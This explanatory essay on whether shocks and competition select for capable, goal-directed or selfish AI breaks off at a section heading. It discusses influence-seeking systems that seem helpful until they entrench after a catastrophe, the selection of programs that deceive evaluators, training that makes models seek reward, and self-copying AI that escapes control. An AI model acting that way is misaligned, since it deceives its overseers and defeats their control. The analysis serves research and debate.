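# Whether environmental shocks and competition select for capable, goal-directed AI systems

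## What it means for shocks and competition to select AI systems

In natural selection, types that survive and multiply faster come to make up more of a population. Biologists developed the idea to explain living things, but its logic does not depend on biology, and a number of writers now apply it to artificial intelligence. They argue roughly that AI systems face power failures, hardware shortages, software flaws and competitors, and that systems that anticipate trouble or outperform their rivals stay in use and get copied, while the others disappear. On this view, after enough rounds the surviving systems will be capable and will pursue goals, whatever their designers intended, and those goals may do little to accommodate people.

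The idea goes back to the English writer Samuel Butler, whose letter *Darwin Among the Machines* appeared in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper, in June 1863. Butler suggested that machines are selected for their usefulness to people, much as plants and animals are selected by nature, and he expected machines to replace us as the dominant beings on earth.

The modern argument tends to run three claims together. One is that selection favours capability, including foresight. Another is that it favours goal-directed systems, meaning systems that choose actions by their expected effect on some outcome and change them when circumstances change. The last is that it favours goals hostile or indifferent to people. Evidence for one of these claims need not support the next. Suppose weather services keep whichever forecasting model predicts storms best and scrap the rest. Over the years the models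 will become very good at foresight, yet a forecast is all they produce, and there is no outcome they are trying to bring about. Or take an agent that runs a hospital's backup power, under managers who replace it whenever a patient comes to harm. Here selection does favour a system that plans and that changes its plan when a generator fails. It also favours one that protects patients. (Selection works only on what systems do, so an agent that protects patients merely because somebody checks would survive just as well.)

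### The conditions for selection

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out the usual test for natural selection in *The Units of Selection* (1970). A population will evolve while three conditions hold: its members differ from one another, those differences go along with different rates of survival and reproduction, and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce. Lewontin left the mechanism of inheritance open, so culture qualifies as well as genes.

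Variation arises easily among AI systems because companies release many versions of their models and customers adapt them further, through extra training or a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each task). New systems inherit traits from earlier ones through copied weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour) and reused development methods. Dan Hendrycks (2023) points out in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that even a laboratory that trains a new model from scratch reuses architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. A system succeeds when people or programs keep running copies of it and base its successors on it.

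What to count as an individual is less obvious, since one model may run as thousands of copies. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026), which models when AI systems gain by helping people, defines an individual as a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model. A lineage is a group of these individuals that share an inherited policy, such as one model family and its successors. A generation is one cycle of training and deployment, which lasts between three months and a year, so 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. Fitness is how fast a type multiplies relative to the others in a given environment.

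Researchers can already produce this kind of selection on a small scale. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a market of twenty agents that all ran on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts. Each round, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers and earned money for submitting any answer, even a wrong one. Agents with reworded copies of the most profitable agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. In one version of the market, wrong answers brought a heavy fine, and average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% over 25 rounds. In another, wrong answers brought no fine, but agents paid for every token (word or fragment of a word) they wrote. By the end, prompts in this version contained lines such as "Silence is mandatory", and accuracy had fallen from 37% to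 10% because a model makes more arithmetic errors when it writes out less of its working.

No agent knew the payment rule, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so strategy on the agents' part cannot explain the result. The rewording cannot explain it either, because in a control version where agents dropped out at random, accuracy if anything rose, from 38% to 67%, though the change was too uneven across the ten runs to be statistically significant. This is a toy market with one model and one kind of task, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that selection favours capability as such. Selection favoured whatever earned payment, and accuracy changed as a side effect, even though payment did not depend on it.

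Lewontin's conditions are also fairly easy to meet. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out that a population can meet them to a greater or lesser degree, and that AI is some way from the textbook case. In the textbook case, variation comes in small steps and traits pass from parent to offspring, whereas AI developers redesign systems in large leaps and borrow from their competitors, which mixes the lines of descent. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris models AI programs that design their own successors, while people decide how much computing power each line of descent receives. Without further assumptions, average fitness need not rise over time and can even shrink towards zero, because nothing guarantees that a successful program will design successful offspring. Harris proves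 that fitness converges on the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some minimum chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, one that goes on reproducing the same design.

### Training, choosing and copying

In AI, "selection" covers processes that act on different things. Training adjusts a model's weights to make behaviour that scored well more likely, so it selects among patterns of computation inside a single model. These can include patterns that nobody intended. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, found with OpenAI in 2026 that reinforcement learning (training by reward) can make a model more inclined to seek reward, to the point where it may act against its developers' intentions.

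Developers and buyers then choose among finished models, as when a laboratory picks which candidate to release or a firm switches subscriptions. Unlike a drought or a market crash, they have purposes and can look ahead, but they can reward only what they can observe. In Harris's model, if programs get extra computing power for fooling human evaluators, on top of what they get for real ability, evolution favours both ability and deception.

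In unsupervised copying, a program spreads from machine to machine without anyone's approval, for as long as it finds hardware that will run it. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make this the dividing line between "breeder" conditions, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, and "ecosystem" conditions, where they do neither.

These processes can work against one another. Lewontin describes a biological example in the mould *Aspergillus*, where an abnormal self-copying particle crowds out the normal kind inside the cell, but a mould left with only abnormal particles dies. Similarly, training might strengthen a habit that gets the model withdrawn once customers notice it. So evidence that training favours a trait does not settle whether the trait will spread. Shocks mainly affect systems already in use, because a training run can reward a model for coping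 with a power failure only if the training tasks include something like one.

### Why shared shocks change the winner

A shock here means an event that harms many members of a population at the same time, such as an asteroid impact, a power failure or a flaw in shared software. A small example shows why it matters that the harm is simultaneous.

In a hypothetical example, there are two types of AI system, and shocks occur at random in 5% of generations. Type A doubles its numbers in a normal generation, but a shock cuts them to 1% of their previous level. Type B grows only 1.8-fold in a normal generation but keeps 90% of its numbers through a shock.

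| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in a normal generation | 2 | 1.8 |
| Growth in a shock | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Average offspring, with 5% shocks | 1.90 | 1.76 |
| Typical growth per generation over the long run, with 5% shocks | 1.53 | 1.74 |

A loses to B despite having more offspring on average, because population sizes multiply from one generation to the next. Over twenty generations, the expected number of shocks is one. With one shock, A doubles nineteen times and shrinks a hundredfold once, in any order, so it ends about 5,200 times as large as it began, while B ends about 64,000 times as large. Over a hundred generations with five shocks, B outgrows A by a factor of roughly 266,000.

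The quantity that predicts this is the long-run growth rate, the average logarithm of a type's growth per generation. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the average of the logarithms keeps track of a product in the way an ordinary average keeps track of a sum. If p is the share of generations with a shock, the rates are:

- Type A: (1 − p) × ln 2 + p × ln 0.01
- Type B: (1 − p) × ln 1.8 + p × ln 0.9

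Setting the two equal gives p ≈ 0.023, so B prevails once shocks come in more than about 2.3% of generations. This is because A gains about 11% on B in each normal generation but falls behind by a factor of 90 in each shock, so it needs about 43 normal generations to make up for one shock. With Lo and Zhao's cycles of three months to a year, the break-even point is one shock every 11 to 44 years. A has the higher ordinary average until shocks reach about 18% of generations, so using that average to predict the winner gives the wrong answer when the shock rate is between about 2.3% and 18%.

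The average misleads because a few lucky histories raise it. At a 5% shock rate, about 36% of twenty-generation stretches contain no shock, and in those A grows a millionfold. The philosopher of biology Elliott Sober illustrates the problem in *The Two Faces of Fitness* (2001) with an example from Lewontin and Cohen. Each year, a population has a 90% chance of growing by 10% and a 10% chance of falling to 30% of its size. Its expected size rises by 2% a year, yet it is almost certain to die out. Among a very large number of such populations followed for a thousand years, nearly all would vanish, but a handful would become so large that the average size across all of them would still grow by 2% a year.

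All this assumes that A systems share their luck. If each system instead fails independently, with the same 5% chance, then about one in twenty A systems in a large population fails in every generation, the rest double, and the type grows by a steady factor of 1.90 per generation, which beats B. Sober, following the biologist John Gillespie, gives the general pattern. When a whole type has good and bad generations together, variability lowers its fitness by roughly half the variance in offspring number. When individuals draw their luck separately, the reduction is the variance divided by the population size, which becomes negligible as the population grows. AI systems seem more exposed to shared luck than most organisms, since copies of a model may have the same weights, cloud provider and bugs. A lineage that runs on varied hardware and software turns some of its shared risk into separate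 risks.

Lo and Zhao set out the general theorem that if shocks are independent from one generation to the next, the type with the higher long-run growth rate will eventually outnumber the other by any given factor. But this can take a long time, which may limit how far the result applies to real systems. A type that a shock would wipe out entirely has a long-run growth rate of minus infinity, however rare the shock, but it may still dominate for thousands of generations before the shock arrives.

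The calculation also doesn't require type B to be clever. B gives up some growth in good times to lose less in bad times, a strategy biologists call bet-hedging. It might do this by forecasting shocks, but it might equally keep spare copies in another country, run on sturdier hardware, or have owners who restore it afterwards. Shocks select for resilience, the ability to survive or recover by any of these means. Whether they favor foresight depends partly on how much growth it sacrifices compared with the other means.

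### Shocks and rivals

Competition is a different kind of pressure, and selection can occur without it. Lewontin borrows Darwin's example of a plant at the edge of a desert, which struggles against drought rather than other plants. Two strains of bacteria in a flask with more food than they can use also undergo selection if one divides faster.

Shocks typically do not respond to the precautions taken against them, so a precaution that works keeps working. A drought does not get drier because plants have grown longer roots, and a data centre's backup generator is just as useful in a blackout when every other data centre has one too. Rivals, however, do respond. If one company cuts the price of its AI agent, the advantage lasts until its competitors do the same, and then they all have to find a new one. The calculations for types A and B therefore do not carry over directly to competition,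 because they assume fixed growth figures for each type, whereas among rivals these figures depend on the make-up of the population. Lewontin thought that such dependence might even be the rule in nature.

The two pressures plausibly also favour different traits. A fixed defence can be enough against a flood, but a system facing an opponent who looks for a way round its defence has more to gain from modelling the opponent and changing its plan, which is closer to goal-directed behaviour. An argument that competition selects for goal-directed systems therefore does not by itself show that shocks such as asteroids and power failures do too. Some events combine both pressures. A flaw in shared software is a shock because it harms every system that runs the software, but the attackers who exploit it may adapt to the defenders' responses.

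### Hostile and indifferent goals

A goal is hostile if pursuing it includes harming or subduing people. For example, a military agent may have orders to kill the crews of enemy air defences. An agent with an indifferent goal gives human interests no weight but has no wish to harm anyone. If its only aim is to run a data centre as cheaply as possible, it might drain the river that supplies a town's drinking water without considering the town.

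Selection would spread hostility only where harming people itself brings some advantage, but indifference can spread more easily, wherever regard for people has some disadvantage and nobody rewards it. Hendrycks's warning is mostly about indifference. He expects successful agents to pursue their own interests "with little regard for humans", and he stresses that selfish behaviour doesn't require malice. How much harm an indifferent system does depends a good deal on what it needs from people. For example, the data-centre agent would have a reason to leave the river alone if its repair crews lived in the town.

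## The case that competition favours selfish AI

Most later writers on AI and evolution respond to an argument made by Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. He argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition between firms and between armed forces will weaken people's control over it. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and infers that the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic systems, but he expects the selfish ones to outcompete them.

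### How competition weakens control

In the story he uses to illustrate this, companies at first give AI systems routine work and check the results. After months without a correction, the checks begin to look like a waste of money, and managers drop them. Then they replace detailed instructions with open-ended ones and give the systems bank accounts and the power to hire and fire, since an agent that keeps asking for permission is slow. Companies that hold back lose business to those that don't, so everyone gives up a little more control to keep pace, even though nobody wants to lose it.

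Companies also differ in the limits they set on their agents. One might tell its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can and has some extra options, so Hendrycks expects it to do better overall. This follows only if the extra options have no drawbacks. Courts, insurers and customers may punish a company whose agent breaks the law, and an agent that deceives regulators may deceive its owner too. The advantage of looser limits therefore depends on how often people detect the misconduct.

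He compares two game-playing programs as evidence that competition has already eroded safety. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 using explicit rules that people could inspect, searching some 200 million moves a second. AlphaZero, from the 2010s, started with only the rules of the game and learned by playing against itself. It was stronger and could learn other games, but its decisions were much harder to explain. The comparison shows developers giving up transparency for performance. It is weak evidence about selfishness, though, because AlphaZero had no more tendency than Deep Blue to work against its makers.

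Next comes the claim that Lewontin's conditions hold for AI. Hendrycks relies here on the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. In the form that Harris derives, it reads:

change in the average trait = covariance of the trait with relative fitness + average change between parent and offspring

The covariance is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more successors. Suppose half of all agents are lax, meaning they break rules when they benefit from it, and they leave 1.2 successors for every one that a strict agent leaves. Selection then raises the lax share from 50% to 54.5% in one generation. But if developers retrain a tenth of the lax agents' successors to be strict, the share falls to 49.1%. So disregard for people might not spread even if Lewontin's conditions hold. That depends on whether it helps systems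 multiply and how much people correct it between generations.

### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it increases an agent's own propagation, often at the expense of others. For example, male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mothers then become ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions care for all cubs would spread less than the genes of the males that kill, regardless of what the lions intend. He says that an AI system that takes over a task and leaves a worker jobless is likewise often behaving selfishly, even though it doesn't intend to.

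He expects several such traits to help AI systems spread. If staff depend on a system for their daily work, they will hesitate to switch it off, so it outlasts one they could easily do without. A system that gathers money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has reason to keep it and adopt more like it. And a system that tells customers what they want to hear may keep those who would have left a more honest one.

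The definition may make it too easy to get from selection to selfishness. Whatever selection favours is good at propagating itself, since that is what being favoured means. If that were enough to make something selfish, wheat and a popular spelling checker would be selfish too. But Hendrycks concludes that selfish AI systems will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". This is a claim about how they treat people, and it doesn't follow from their being good at spreading. His own list of traits that could help an AI system spread starts with being useful to its user.

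So "selfish" does shift in meaning from "spreads well" to "disregards people". The argument can still hold if it has a further premise, that helping people will at some point lead a system to lose more copies than it gains. Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine* that whether this happens depends on who controls the copying. Hendrycks defends the premise mostly in his discussion of cooperation.

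### Why cooperation may leave people out

Cooperation is common in nature. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving a colony. Hendrycks reviews the mechanisms that biologists use to explain cooperation and concludes that several of them would lead evolving AI systems to help one another but not people.

Reciprocity means helping those who may return the favour, or helping to earn a good reputation. It works only while the other side has something to offer. He points out that people cooperate with one another but rarely with ravens, and he expects AI systems far more capable than us to have just as little to gain from cooperating with us.

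Kin selection favours helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene for helping spreads when r × b > c, where r measures how closely the two are related, b is the benefit to the relative, and c is the loss to the helper. (Hendrycks reverses the inequality, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) For two identical copies of a model, r is 1, so selection would favour any sacrifice that benefits the other copy more than it harms the helper. For an AI system and a person, r is close to zero, so hardly any benefit to the person would be large enough for selection to favour helping. Kin selection would therefore make AI systems favour their own kind.

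Group selection, in which groups of cooperators outcompete other groups, has a similar problem. A group of AI systems and people will beat a group of AI systems alone only if the people add something. Selection between groups can also make their members harsher towards outsiders. Chimpanzees, for example, cooperate within their own troop but viciously attack other troops.

Hendrycks doubts that anyone should rely on highly intelligent AI systems to work out that harming people is wrong and act accordingly. This would protect us only if there are moral truths that reason can discover, those truths are good for people when AI systems apply them, and the systems act on them. An AI system that concluded it should maximise total pleasure, for example, might decide to replace people with digital minds that need less space and energy.

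The reciprocity and group-selection arguments both depend on the assumption that people will eventually have nothing useful to contribute. That is a forecast about technology and the economy, which evolutionary theory can't supply. Until it comes true, the same mechanisms favour systems that work well with people. Hendrycks has more hope for well-designed incentives, something like an artificial conscience, and institutions in which cooperators band together against exploitation.

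### What a shock does to systems that seek influence

Hendrycks focuses mainly on competition between systems in use. Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a process that starts earlier, during training. Developers search through an enormous number of policies, meaning ways of choosing actions, and keep those that score well. A policy that seeks influence, broadly meaning power and resources, will score well if it is sophisticated enough, because doing well in training is a good way to gain influence later. The developers then can't use the score to distinguish it from a policy that pursues the goal they intended.

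Christiano says he does not know how often this would happen. One reason for concern is that many different goals give a system some reason to seek influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target. One reason for reassurance is that training modifies successful policies gradually, so a policy might settle into roughly the right behaviour before it is clever enough to benefit from seeking influence. But he adds that once a policy is that clever, making it seek influence slightly more could raise its score as much as improving its understanding of the intended goal. He finds it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would arise almost every time despite a determined effort to prevent it.

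Apollo Research found that reinforcement learning can make a model more inclined to seek reward. This gives some support to the claim that competition favours selfish AI but doesn't confirm it, because a model might seek a high score on its current task without caring about influence afterwards.

After deployment, people give more responsibility to systems that seem helpful and honest, so the best strategy for an influence-seeking system is to seem that way. It might earn money for its owners or give sensible advice for years. People can weed out such systems only while they understand the systems better than the systems understand the tests. If people automate the testing, the automated testers are subject to the same selection.

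The shock comes late in this story, after training and deployment have already selected the influence-seekers. By then, society depends so heavily on AI that it could not recover if many automated systems failed together. The influence-seekers did better by behaving well while people could still recover and replace them, but now they may do better by securing their position in the aftermath of a catastrophe.

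A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack then creates a period of particular vulnerability. Some automated systems fail because conditions no longer resemble those they were trained for. Their failures change conditions further, causing other systems to fail, and frightened people make mistakes too. When the cascade is over, powerful influence-seeking systems remain, and people are probably unable to remove them.

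So the shock sets off the cascade and makes recovery harder, but it does not make systems seek influence. This differs from the example of types A and B, where repeated shocks gradually favour one type of system over the other. The shock isn't essential either, since Christiano also describes a version with no visible catastrophe, in which military leaders give an order and find that nobody carries it out. The version with a shock also requires the influence-seekers to cope with unfamiliar conditions better than the systems failing around them, which is possible but not obvious if they were trained similarly.

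He adds that small failures would probably occur along the way, such as an automated company that takes its customers' money and disappears. If people get good at catching these early, they may never see a medium-sized failure that would persuade them to pay for expensive precautions.

### Evolution with and without a breeder

Müller and colleagues are more cautious than Hendrycks about how far things have gone. They think current trends may soon produce evolvable AI, meaning AI whose components, learning rules and deployment conditions can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a passage Boudry quotes in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, they suggest that the critical milestone may be when AI is complex enough to evolve more complexity. AI could reach that point well before it matched human intelligence.

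Their examples of breeder scenarios include methods in which developers generate many versions of a prompt, keep those that score best on a test, and vary them again. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* also lists AutoML-Zero among the experiments they draw on. In this project, Google researchers evolved machine-learning algorithms from basic mathematical operations. The algorithms improved at their assigned tasks because the researchers kept the ones that did best.

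In an ecosystem scenario, nobody chooses which traits are selected for. The main example is Tierra, a simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Small programs copied themselves inside a computer and competed for memory and processing time. Some lost the code they needed to copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code instead. These parasites spread, resistant hosts evolved, and then other programs began to exploit the parasites, although nobody had designed any of these behaviours.

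Tierra is good evidence that exploitation can evolve when copying is uncontrolled, but it does not show that selection produces intelligent systems with goals of their own. The parasites were selfish in Hendrycks's sense, but they were not more capable or goal-directed. They had no plan or model of their hosts, and they succeeded partly by becoming simpler.

AI could evolve much faster than living things. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, where Szathmáry works, points out that AI systems can pass on improvements they acquire during use and improve by design without waiting for a lucky mutation. They can also borrow a working part from an unrelated system. Bacteria do something similar when they take up genes for antibiotic resistance from other species, but a programmer or an AI agent can choose a useful component and adapt it on purpose.

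According to Müller and colleagues, some current methods are already moving towards the ecosystem scenario. Their leading example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one, has a language model write a new version, and tests the result. The agents can become better at rewriting themselves in the process. Boudry replies that this is still breeding, because people chose the coding tests that decide which agents have successors. He seems right about the current method. But the agents now produce the variation, which leaves people with the tests as their main means of control.

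Those tests may not be enough. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) raises the concern that breeders of complex AI have to judge it by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails disastrously in one task out of a million, a test of 100,000 tasks has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. Over a billion tasks in use, the same system would fail about a thousand times. Unlike breeding for milk or fur, breeding for intelligence also narrows the gap in ability that lets the breeder stay in charge.

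Imperfect attempts at control could make matters worse once AI systems copy themselves freely. Müller and colleagues compare this with antibiotics. If a clean-up removes 99% of escaped copies, the remaining 1% start the next generation, and any inherited trait that helped them survive the clean-up becomes more common. This is a strong argument against relying on clean-ups after an escape, but it applies only where copies already spread without permission.

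The boundary between the two scenarios is also hard to locate. When a company publishes a model's weights, thousands of users may modify and copy it, each for their own reasons. People still make all the choices, but no single breeder controls the outcome. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction useful but want measurable thresholds so that regulators can tell when a deployed system has become evolvable enough to need controls.

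### The demand for a model

In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen made a more basic complaint in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* He wrote that evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models, and asked why Hendrycks supported such an extreme conclusion with a purely verbal argument. Cowen wanted a model with two ingredients.

One objection is that people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, at least early on. Few people want ruthless assistants, so it is unclear why ruthlessness should spread. Hendrycks allows for user preferences but adds that a system can also succeed by merely appearing useful. Without a model of this competition, it is hard to say which effect would be stronger.

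Cowen also uses the principal-agent contract, in which an owner who can't observe an agent's effort pays it according to results. If the owner charges the agent a fixed fee and lets it keep everything it earns above that, an agent that doesn't mind risk will work as hard as the owner could want, because all the gains and losses are its own. An agent that dislikes risk will need some guaranteed pay and will slack off a little. If it stopped working altogether, people would stop investing in it, and selection would work against it.

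For such a contract to work, the agent has to care about its pay, and the owner has to be able to measure the right result. Christiano gives reasons to worry about measurement. If people judge an automated police system by the number of complaints, for instance, it can improve its figures by suppressing complaints. A contract tied to that number would strengthen the incentive to suppress them.

Harris's model of self-designing AI programs, published three years later, fits Cowen's first request well, although Harris did not write it as a reply. In the model, people allocate computing power, so programs multiply if they please people, whether by being capable or by deceiving them. Harris assumes that the contributions of capability and deception to fitness add together, and both rise to their maximum under the conditions that make fitness converge on its highest reachable value.

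Even a small advantage compounds over generations. If deception gives one of two equally capable lines of programs 10% more computing power in each generation, that line will be about 117 times as large as the other after fifty generations. But if evaluators caught deception often enough that it reduced a line's computing power on balance, selection would favour honesty. Harris suggests judging programs by objective tasks instead of human impressions. This would remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, though programs might still find ways to cheat on the tasks.

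The model also shows when people benefit from selection for what they reward. If a program's expected benefit to people varies smoothly with its fitness and has a lower limit, the average benefit settles at the level that goes with the highest fitness. That level may be high or low, depending on how well what people reward matches their interests. Without a lower limit, a single disastrous program could outweigh all the rest, even when nearly every program is close to the highest fitness.

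Harris's model does not settle the dispute between Cowen and Hendrycks, because it leaves out contracts, communication between AI systems and any strategic response to what people do. The omissions matter because Cowen expects contracts to keep AI systems useful, while Hendrycks expects the systems to find ways around human control. Lo and Zhao's later model addresses another part of the question by making the value of helping people depend on the shocks that AI systems face.

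## The case that selection favours intelligence over any fixed goal

Hendrycks expects competition to make AI systems selfish. Other writers expect it to gradually remove the systems' original goals, leaving only a drive to survive or to become more intelligent. They present this as an objection to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal.

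### Goals that are possible and goals that last

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that, in principle, nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. A final (or terminal) goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. A machine could have all these skills and use them only to count grains of sand or to make as many paperclips as possible, which has since become the standard example.

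Bostrom allows some exceptions to his thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent wish to be stupid could exist but might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that the thesis doesn't imply it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent system a goal we choose.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, distinguishes two forms of the claim. The weak form is that a paperclip maximiser exists among all possible designs. The strong form adds that it need not be twisted, inefficient or unstable when it reflects on itself. Neither form addresses how common such agents would be after many rounds of competition. They could be possible but rare, just as many playable chess openings rarely appear in top tournaments because they lose too often.

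### Three accounts of what survives

Anthony Berglas argues in *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, that existing is the only goal that lasts. He imagines several superintelligent paperclip makers that people no longer control. A random error makes one of them stop pursuing paperclips and work only to keep existing. Because it no longer uses resources to make paperclips, it gradually becomes better at surviving than the others and displaces them. Berglas compares a designed goal to a pencil balanced on its point, which may stay up for a long time but won't right itself once it falls.

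He uses "goal" loosely, though. He says that an apple tree's real goal is the continued existence of its genes, and that it makes apples only because people then look after it. That describes how apples benefit the tree, which has no aims. One reader similarly pointed out that Deep Blue had no goal of existing in the ordinary sense. So the argument gives a reason to expect systems whose behaviour keeps them in existence, but those systems need not want to exist or be goal-directed at all.

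The AI researcher Steve Omohundro used the term "basic AI drives" for drives such as self-preservation, efficiency and acquiring resources, which help with almost any goal. Most writers treat them as instrumental, meaning that an agent pursues them as a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Land argues that they "exhaust the domain of real purposes", in a passage that Malcolm Pollack quotes in *Of Machines and Monkeys*. Land says that nature has never produced a terminal goal, meaning one pursued for its own sake, except by exaggerating an instrumental one. Parental love might be an example, because it helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but parents care about their children for the children's own sake.

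Pollack finds this history plausible, but he points out that if nature has no higher purpose, he is free to choose any goal he likes, including the happiness of human societies. This seems a fair reply, because where a goal came from does not determine which goals an agent can hold now. The goals evolution has given us are also quite particular, including a liking for sugar and a love of one's own children, and these are far from a general drive towards capability.

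The most detailed version is *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 essay by a writer called lumpenspace. Building on Land's argument, lumpenspace accepts that strange minds are possible but denies that a system that reflects on itself, improves itself and competes in a complex world would stay loyal to some petty goal left over from training. Because intelligence, unlike a claw, helps in nearly every niche and improves every other means, lumpenspace expects selection to favour systems that value it for its own sake. The essay also cites people, whose ancient drives for status and exploration have developed into pursuits such as category theory and building space rockets, though lumpenspace concedes that other old drives, such as the taste for sugar, persist.

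These arguments imply that selection would eliminate the goal of making paperclips, but they differ on which goals would remain. Berglas's reasoning implies that valuing intelligence for its own sake is also a handicap, because an AI that proves theorems for their own sake uses computing power that an AI concerned only with survival would save. The April 2026 essay argues instead that a system that merely fills the universe with copies of itself has stopped improving, so better systems will overrun it. That holds only as long as extra intelligence keeps bringing further advantage.

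None of these writers concludes that the surviving AIs would be kind. Berglas finds it hard to see what would motivate altruism in an AI that has no children or tribe. Land, as Pollack describes him, prefers a future of ever more intelligence even if human concerns are abandoned. lumpenspace writes that a real superintelligence might be "dangerous, cold, and utterly indifferent to whether we survive". A system whose goal is to become more intelligent could use land, electricity and computer chips just as much as one whose goal is to make paperclips, so these arguments suggest that its goals would be indifferent to humans at best.

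### What a narrow goal costs

The selection argument works only if a narrow goal puts a system at some disadvantage, and lumpenspace suggests several. A paperclip maximiser has to preserve its concept of a paperclip as its understanding of the world changes. If it starts describing everything as quantum fields, it still has to work out which patterns in those fields count as paperclips. It also has to refuse changes to its own motives that would make it more adaptable, and defend itself against rivals without these burdens.

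Unforeseen dangers could add to the disadvantage of having a fixed goal. Suppose one AI studies only what it expects to be useful for making paperclips, while another values understanding for its own sake and studies everything from volcanoes to cryptography. The second is more likely to know something useful when a danger arrives that neither expected. But it will also have spent resources learning a great deal that it never uses, so it has an overall advantage only if such dangers are frequent or severe enough. A paperclip maximiser that knows it may face surprises can also acquire some general knowledge as a precaution.

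The speed of selection depends heavily on the share of its resources a lineage diverts to its goal. If two lineages would both double every generation, but one diverts 1% of its resources to its goal, that lineage will be half the size of its rival after 69 generations. With Lo and Zhao's generation lengths, that takes between 17 and 69 years. If the goal takes up only a millionth of its resources, falling that far behind takes about 690,000 generations, or at least 170,000 years.

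Nobody has measured this burden for an advanced AI. It might be small because, as Bostrom notes, an agent can change how it represents its goal when its picture of the world changes. He adds that an agent may discard parts of its goal that take more resources to store than they are worth. That would save resources but would also be a small step towards the kind of change lumpenspace predicts.

### Capability as a means to any goal

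A paperclip maximiser doesn't have to start making paperclips straight away. Bostrom argues that survival, intelligence, technology and resources are useful for almost any final goal, so a sufficiently intelligent agent will tend to pursue them. The maximiser could spend a million years growing and turn to paperclips once it had beaten every rival. Until then it might act much like an agent that values capability for its own sake, and selection wouldn't favour one over the other. In the discussion of Berglas's essay, one reader argued that a patient paperclip maximiser could even beat a less patient power-seeking AI.

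The April 2026 essay accepts that a system can use intelligence without valuing it, but argues that the system's motives must also remain stable as it reflects, revises its understanding of the world and encounters things it didn't expect. A goal kept in the background for a million years could be lost at many points.

An agent has a reason to guard its goal, since it is more likely to achieve the goal if it keeps it. One reader of Berglas's essay suggested that an AI could keep several synchronised copies of its source code. Another replied that an AI might want to preserve its goal but be unable to. Before each upgrade, a less intelligent version has to predict what a more intelligent one will do, and nobody knows how reliable such predictions can be.

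Even if goals do get lost, the change need not be towards intelligence. When a narrow goal barely hinders an agent, losing it brings almost no advantage, and which goals spread will depend largely on luck, as with genes in genetic drift. So the objection seems to succeed against the claim that competition alone would remove narrow goals, unless those goals carry a substantial disadvantage that a patient agent can't avoid.

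### One early winner

Selection between AI systems also stops if one of them wins outright. Bostrom calls an agent a "singleton" if it has no significant rivals and can decide global policy alone. If a paperclip maximiser becomes a singleton, it no longer matters that its goal might have lost in a longer contest.

In the 1% example, if the paperclip lineage begins with a thousand times its rival's resources, it stays ahead for 687 generations, or roughly 170 to 690 years, even if it does nothing to stop the rival. It would probably try to stop it, because, as a reader pointed out to Berglas, destroying competitors while they are young leads to more paperclips in the long run.

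Berglas agrees that natural selection would not apply to a single AI without competition, but he doubts that the AI would remain free of competition. It would run on many computers and consist of many components, and any part that began to improve itself would dominate the rest. This worry is reasonable, because the AI's own parts could vary and compete. But the AI would have good reason to stop them from changing or copying themselves without permission, and it might succeed.

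lumpenspace treats the possibility of an early winner as the real crux and gives two replies. One is that the winner would still have to repair itself, police its descendants and prepare for threats that it can't fully model, all of which takes intelligence. That is a good reason for the winner to stay intelligent, but it could do so for the sake of paperclips. The other is that an AI clever enough to defeat everyone would notice that its goal was an accident of training. It probably would notice, but that alone gives it no reason to drop the goal. Parents can learn the evolutionary explanation for their love and go on loving their children.

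This leaves a serious gap in the selection argument. The size of the gap depends on whether one AI can get far enough ahead to end the competition, which we can't determine from a theory of selection among many competitors.

### Why ants do so well

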